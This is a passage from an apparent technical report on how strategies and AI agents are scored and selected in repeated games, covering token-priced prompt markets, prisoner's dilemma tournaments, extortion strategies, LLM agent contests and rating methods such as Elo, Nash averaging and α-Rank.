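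Accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 percentage points, which is not statistically significant with ten runs and a correction for multiple tests ($p = 0.12$). If the rise is real, perhaps because the model tends to add advice about working carefully when it rewrites a prompt, it would account for about half of the 57-point rise in the market with fines. Final accuracy was still significantly higher in the market with fines than in the neutral condition, but token use was not, so selection may not have contributed to the increase in tokens.

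Selection clearly caused the change in the market that charged for tokens, where accuracy and token use both fell. In the neutral condition, both drifted upwards. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" spread because they saved money, but they also stopped the model from writing out the working it needed to get the answers right.

In that market, a prompt's share rose and fell with its reward, but the reward had little to do with the quality of the answers. The most common prompts at the end still lost money on average, but more slowly than the others. An agent that writes 160 tokens loses 60 units per round, compared with a loss of 209 at the start.

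### What this means for deployed assistants

These simulations show which way a population would move if users could see each other's payoffs and copied those with higher payoffs. They do not predict how many people will use a given assistant. Willis and colleagues point out that their model leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and anything users want besides payoff. Real users also rarely know how well someone else's assistant negotiates or shares a resource. They may use an assistant because it is cheap, came with their phone, or is what they are used to. An assistant can therefore become the most common without earning its users more than its rivals would.

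Defaults also differ from copying in that they can change the behaviour of many users at once. In a public goods group of 64 where nobody contributes, a user who starts contributing alone loses 0.97 points per round. If one company supplies 80% of the group and makes contributing the default, each of its users gets 1.6 points per round instead of 1. The other 20% get 2.6, because they share in the pool and keep their own point.

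The majority in this example is better off than before but earns one point less than the minority. If users compared payoffs and could switch easily, they would start to leave the majority, which would lower everyone's reward. If most users kept the default out of habit, both the majority and the payoff gap could last.

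## What different ways of scoring a strategy reveal

Which strategy is best depends on the score used. The table compares always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and always-defect on five scores, using the payoffs for long matches with a 1% mistake rate. The first and fourth rows are for the population of 14 tit-for-tat, 4 always-cooperate and 2 always-defect agents.

| Score | What it measures | Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always-defect |
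|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | What an agent earns among its present partners | 2.65 | 2.10 | 1.66 |
| Self-play payoff | What everyone earns if all use the strategy | 2.98 | 2.00 | 1.02 |
| Worst case | The least it earns against any of the three | 0.04 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Average margin | How far it outscores its present opponents | −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Incentive | What a partner gains by always cooperating instead of always defecting | −0.98 | 1.90 | −0.98 |

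Each strategy ranks first in at least one row. Ranking the strategies by margin exactly reverses their ranking by payoff. With these payoffs, a player's margin in a match is four times the difference between its opponent's cooperation rate and its own, so the less cooperative player always wins the match.

Tit-for-tat ranks first only when strategies are scored by how much incentive they give a partner to cooperate. A partner earns 2.95 by always cooperating with it and 1.05 by always defecting. Against the other two strategies, a partner earns more by defecting.

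None of the five scores fully captures what happens when many agents change strategy at once. If all 14 tit-for-tat agents switch to always-cooperate, the population's average payoff rises from 2.17 to 2.78, but about a third of the total gain goes to the two defectors, whose payoff rises from 1.66 to 3.81.

### Three scores for trained agents

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, used scores similar to three of these. They trained agents on Coins, a coin-collecting game like the one Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used, and on a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains a reward of 1 and the opponent loses 2.

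A cooperative policy was trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and a selfish policy on a player's own reward. This version of tit-for-tat starts with the cooperative policy and estimates how much the partner has gained by departing from cooperation. Once that gain passes a threshold, tit-for-tat plays the selfish policy for long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained. A grim version switches to the selfish policy permanently after the partner's first departure.

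| Policy | Coins: self-play | Coins: safety | Coins: incentive | Pong: self-play | Pong: safety | Pong: incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| Tit-for-tat version | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Grim version | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |

A policy's safety is what it earns against a selfish partner minus what a selfish policy would earn against that partner. The cooperative policy has the highest self-play payoff in both games and the worst safety. The tit-for-tat version earns nearly as much in self-play and is the only policy whose partner does better by cooperating. The grim version behaves almost exactly like the selfish one because it treats any unexpected move, even a harmless one, as a defection.

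Incentive also helps predict how a learning partner will adapt. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish agent in Coins against a fixed partner. The agent learned to exploit the partner when it used the cooperative policy, but to cooperate when it used the tit-for-tat version.

### Winning tournaments without winning matches

Axelrod ranked the programs in his tournaments by average score. Tit-for-tat won both the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It would have come last if he had ranked programs by matches won, because tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match.

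Tit-for-tat could average a high score only with opponents that did equally well against it, and the second tournament had plenty of them. In the reproduction by Knight and colleagues, the programs cooperated in 75% of their moves. Tit-for-tat averaged 2.878 points per move and Otto Borufsen's more elaborate variant averaged 2.861, a gap small enough for the variant to win nearly a third of the 25,000 repetitions. The program that had originally come second fell to twelfth, possibly because of a bug that Knight and colleagues found in its surviving code.

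They also tested how much tit-for-tat's victory depended on which other programs entered. When they added 209 other programs one at a time, tit-for-tat still had the highest score in 85% of cases. When they added every possible set of two, three or four of these programs, it came first in 72%, 61% and 75% of cases, respectively. These scores average many repetitions of each match, so luck has little effect, and tit-for-tat lost first place mainly because of which other programs were present.

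With all 209 programs added at once, no original entry placed higher than 16th, and machine-trained programs took most of the top places. Mistakes also hurt tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves in the original tournament, tit-for-tat finished below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. The winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, compared with 70% for tit-for-tat.

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times and counted both points and matches won. Always-defect beat about 162 of its 175 opponents, but it was not among the 15 strategies with the most points. The strategy with the most points, a program trained to maximize its total payoff against a large set of opponents, beat only about 48. None of the top 15 by points was in the top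 15 by matches won.

Tit-for-tat won no matches and no tournaments here. Harper and colleagues suggest that the programs might have become more exploitative if they had been trained to maximize their margin over their opponents instead of their own payoff. The score used in training affects which strategies appear.

### Extortion

Several of the strategies that won the most matches in that tournament were extortionate. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix a linear relation between its own average payoff and its partner's, whatever the partner does. An extortionate player uses this to get a larger share of any gains from cooperation than its partner.

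Take the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a player that makes no mistakes. It cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after it cooperated and its partner defected, and 0.5 after it defected and its partner cooperated. After mutual defection it always defects. Write $v_{CC}$, $v_{CD}$ and $v_{DC}$ for the fractions of rounds with each of the first three outcomes, putting the player's own move first. Over a long match, the player's average probability of cooperating must equal the fraction of rounds in which it cooperates, so

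$$0.8\,v_{CC} + 0.3\,v_{CD} + 0.5\,v_{DC} = v_{CC} + v_{CD}.$$

Now count how much each side earns above the 1 point from mutual defection. The player's surplus is $2v_{CC} - v_{CD} + 3v_{DC}$ and the partner's is $2v_{CC} + 3v_{CD} - v_{DC}$. The player's surplus minus twice the partner's is therefore

$$-2v_{CC} - 7v_{CD} + 5v_{DC},$$

and multiplying the first equation by 10 and rearranging shows that this is zero. The extortioner's surplus is always exactly twice its partner's.

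If an extortioner's partner always defects, both get 1. If the partner always cooperates, it gets 2.14 and the extortioner gets 3.29. A selfish partner that learns from its own rewards can therefore end up cooperating, even though the extortioner then earns more than it does.

The same rule makes extortion fail once it is common. When two extortioners meet, each surplus would have to be twice the other, so both must be zero, and each player earns 1. An extortioner and a tit-for-tat player also earn 1 each, because tit-for-tat keeps the two players' payoffs equal over a long match. Two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes earn 3 each.

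In a large population where a fraction $x$ are these extortioners and the rest cooperate unconditionally, an extortioner earns $3.29 - 2.29x$ and a cooperator earns $3 - 0.86x$. Extortioners spread until they make up 20% of the population, where both types earn 2.83. They still outscore every cooperator they meet by 1.14, but they earn so little against one another that their average reward is no higher than the cooperators'.

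Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze found in 2013 that this makes such strategies evolutionarily unstable, unless the agents using them can recognise each other and behave differently towards their own kind. In the same year, Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that extortioners can help cooperation get started in large populations but do not last there, though they can prevail in very small ones. With only two agents, the one that outscores its opponent also has the highest payoff in the population, so the margin over an opponent matters more in smaller groups.

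Strategies of this type can also be generous, meaning they accept a larger share of the losses when cooperation breaks down. When Knight and colleagues added the entries from a later tournament to Axelrod's, one of these generous strategies came first with 2.834 points per move, while tit-for-tat came fourth with 2.812.

### Testing with unfamiliar partners

An agent may do well only because it has adapted to the partners it trained with. Melting Pot, a set of test environments for reinforcement learners, therefore pairs trained agents with unfamiliar partners. It tests each strategy both as the majority ("resident" mode) and as a minority ("visitor" mode).

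The payoff table shows why both tests are useful. As a lone visitor among 19 tit-for-tat players, an always-cooperate agent earns 2.95, a tit-for-tat agent 2.00 and a defector 1.05. Among 19 unconditional cooperators, the defector earns the most, with 3.96. In a resident test with two defectors among 18 agents of one type, always-cooperate residents earn 2.67 and tit-for-tat residents 1.90, so always-cooperate looks better if only the residents are scored. But the defectors earn 3.81 among the cooperators and 1.05 among the tit-for-tat players. A resident test can therefore miss a strategy's vulnerability to invasion unless it also records what the visitors earn.

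*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that applied the idea to language-model agents. The 25 teams wrote code that controlled the same small model, Google's Gemma 2, so no team could win by using a better one. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to strike and negotiated an alliance between villages. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 they had not seen.

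The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest possible score in each scenario. Only five did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational" agent. Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests their agents had adapted too closely to those scenarios.

Smith and colleagues ranked the agents mainly by Elo, the rating system used in chess, and checked the result with three voting methods. The same three agents ranked highest each time. This suggests that the top three did not depend on the choice of ranking method, but all the methods used the same scenarios. The organisers designed most of these scenarios to reward cooperation, and a contest with more exploitative partners could have had a different winner.

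### Ratings that discount copies

Elo gives each player a single rating and predicts the chance of a win from the difference between two ratings. It works badly when strategies beat each other in a cycle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Go. A version of the program AlphaGo that used a value network won 70% of its games against a version that used a policy network. The policy version won all its games against the program Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Garrido-Merchán likewise warns that average returns can hide such cycles.

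Entering copies of a program can also change the average scores of the others. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, so the three programs are equally good. If someone enters a second copy of C, B's average rises because it now has two opponents that it nearly always beats, and A's average falls. Opponents can be largely redundant without being exact copies. In the reproduction of Axelrod's second tournament, scores against five of the programs accounted for 96% of the variation in overall scores.

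Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove this effect. The method starts with a table of how strongly each agent beats every other agent. Two imaginary players each choose a mixture of agents, each trying to beat the other's mixture. The method finds the Nash equilibrium of this game and rates each agent by how well it does against that mixture. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. In the example with a duplicate, A and B each get a weight of one third, and the two copies of C get one sixth each. All the agents then have a rating of 0, the same as without the copy.

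The method can also rate agents on tasks. One player chooses agents, and the other chooses the tasks hardest for them. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. The human baseline tied with the best programs, although several programs had higher simple average scores. They concluded that the set contained too many games that suited the programs.

They acknowledge that the ratings depend on which agents and tasks are in the data, and that the method assumes an opponent who always picks the hardest test. A small change in the data can also make a rating jump. In one of their examples with three agents, an agent's rating drops from 0 to −1.5 when a parameter crosses one half. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the ratings may depend on only a few tasks, and that users cannot give important tasks more weight.

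Nash averaging has a more basic problem with the prisoner's dilemma, because it works only for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. To use it here, one would have to replace payoffs with margins, the differences between the two players' payoffs, which removes the benefit of mutual cooperation from the data. Always-defect beats both other strategies on margins, so the equilibrium mixture contains only defectors, and the ratings are 0 for always-defect, −0.04 for tit-for-tat and −3.92 for always-cooperate.

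*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* proposes voting instead, treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents. In the population of 20, each partner can rank the three strategies by what they earn against it. Tit-for-tat partners rank always-cooperate first and always-defect last. Cooperators and defectors both rank always-defect first and always-cooperate last. Always-defect wins by two to one if each of the three types has one vote, but always-cooperate wins by 14 to 6 if each of the 20 agents has one. Votes also ignore the size of a difference, so a defecting partner ranks always-defect above tit-for-tat even though it earns only 0.01 points more.

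### A rating for games that are not zero-sum

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea behind Nash averaging to games with any number of players and any payoffs. In its setup, a mediator draws a combination of strategies at random from a known distribution and assigns one strategy to each player. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by committing to a single strategy before the draw. The method finds the equilibrium in which players would lose the most by such a commitment. It then rates each strategy by how much a player would gain by committing to it, so the rating is never above zero. Adding copies of a strategy does not change the ratings.

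The method rates all three strategies equally when applied to the payoff table. The mediator pairs an always-cooperate player with a tit-for-tat player in 66% of matches, two defectors in 33% and two tit-for-tat players in 1%. Players average 2.32 with these pairings, but a player that committed to any one of the three strategies would average 2.00. The tie makes sense because the strategies can displace one another in a cycle, as they did under payoff-biased copying.

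A tie is less useful to someone who has to choose one agent. When Marris and colleagues rated language models on a 2024 benchmark of 18 tasks, four models tied for first because each was the best at something, such as summarizing or writing code. Elo and the simple average ranked the models without ties, but that order depended on how many tasks of each type the benchmark contained.

One experiment also used ratings to select strategies. Each player started with eight random strategies, and the lowest-rated quarter was repeatedly replaced with new random ones. Selecting by deviation rating brought the population closer to equilibrium in both a zero-sum game and a game that was not zero-sum, while selecting by average payoff did so only in the zero-sum game. A strategy with a high average payoff can still be exploitable, so selecting by average payoff may keep the wrong strategies.

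*Nash without Numbers* (2026) replaces numerical scores with grades, so the scores of different tasks do not need to be put on a common scale. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) lets ratings vary with the context, so a language model can rank higher for mathematics than for other work.

### Ranking by long-run share

The method closest to the subject of this report ranks strategies by how common they would become. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, give each player in a game its own population, in which everyone normally uses the same strategy. Occasionally a mutant appears in one population and either takes over or dies out before the next mutant arrives. If the mutant earns $\Delta$ more than the others in its population of $m$ agents, it takes over with probability

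$$\frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of selection. These probabilities determine how often the system moves from each combination of strategies to every other. A standard calculation then gives the fraction of time it spends in each combination, and that fraction is the score.

The payoff table gives two players nine combinations of strategies. From any combination, mutants that earn more than the agents they replace can lead to both populations always defecting, and no such mutant leads away from that state. Once $\alpha$ is large enough, α-Rank therefore gives almost all of the score to always-defect, the strategy with the lowest self-play payoff.

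Omidshafiei and colleagues also describe a single-population version, where a mutant's success depends on what it and a resident earn when they play each other. In a population of 50 with $\alpha = 1$, always-defect has a long-run share of 89%, tit-for-tat has 11%, and always-cooperate has less than 0.1%. At $\alpha = 10$, always-defect has a share of nearly 100%.

This version leaves out the repeated retaliation between tit-for-tat players that gave always-cooperate its lead. It compares only the 2.95 that a lone cooperator earns against a tit-for-tat player with the 2.99 that the tit-for-tat player earns, so the cooperator comes out slightly behind. In pairwise games, it ranks strategies by their margin over their opponents and adds an evolutionary process.

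The ranking can depend on $\alpha$, so Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing. Large games are also hard to rank because the number of strategy combinations grows very fast. Ten players with ten strategies each have ten billion combinations. *α^α-Rank* (2019) uses stochastic optimisation to handle larger cases, and *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) extends the method to games that unfold over many steps.

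*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses α-Rank to compare 16 game-playing algorithms within each game, then combines the results across games with a voting method called Soft Condorcet Optimization. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that this voting method always ranks an agent first if it beats each rival in a majority of the votes.

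### The case for returns

Plain returns are the natural way to check whether a reinforcement learner is learning, because they are what it is trained to increase. They also take little extra computation, since a simulation produces them anyway. By contrast, a full table of results for the 176 strategies in the tournament by Harper and colleagues needs 15,400 pairings, and in a population of neural networks someone must first work out which strategy each agent uses.

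A strategy's average return also depends on how many copies of each opponent are present. This is a flaw in a benchmark, where entering the same program 14 times adds no information, but it is often appropriate in a population. An agent that joins a population with 14 tit-for-tat players will meet all 14, and they account for most of what it earns. A simple average over its actual partners is therefore more useful for predicting its reward than a rating that treats the 14 as one strategy.

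A strategy's share of the population is also an unreliable measure of its quality. In the stag hunt, α-Rank ranks hunting hare first, although everyone would earn more if they all hunted stag. Comparing agents' returns does not reveal this problem, because every agent in a population of hare hunters earns the same. Comparing self-play payoffs, which are what each strategy earns when everyone uses it, does reveal it and takes only one more simulation, in which everyone hunts stag.
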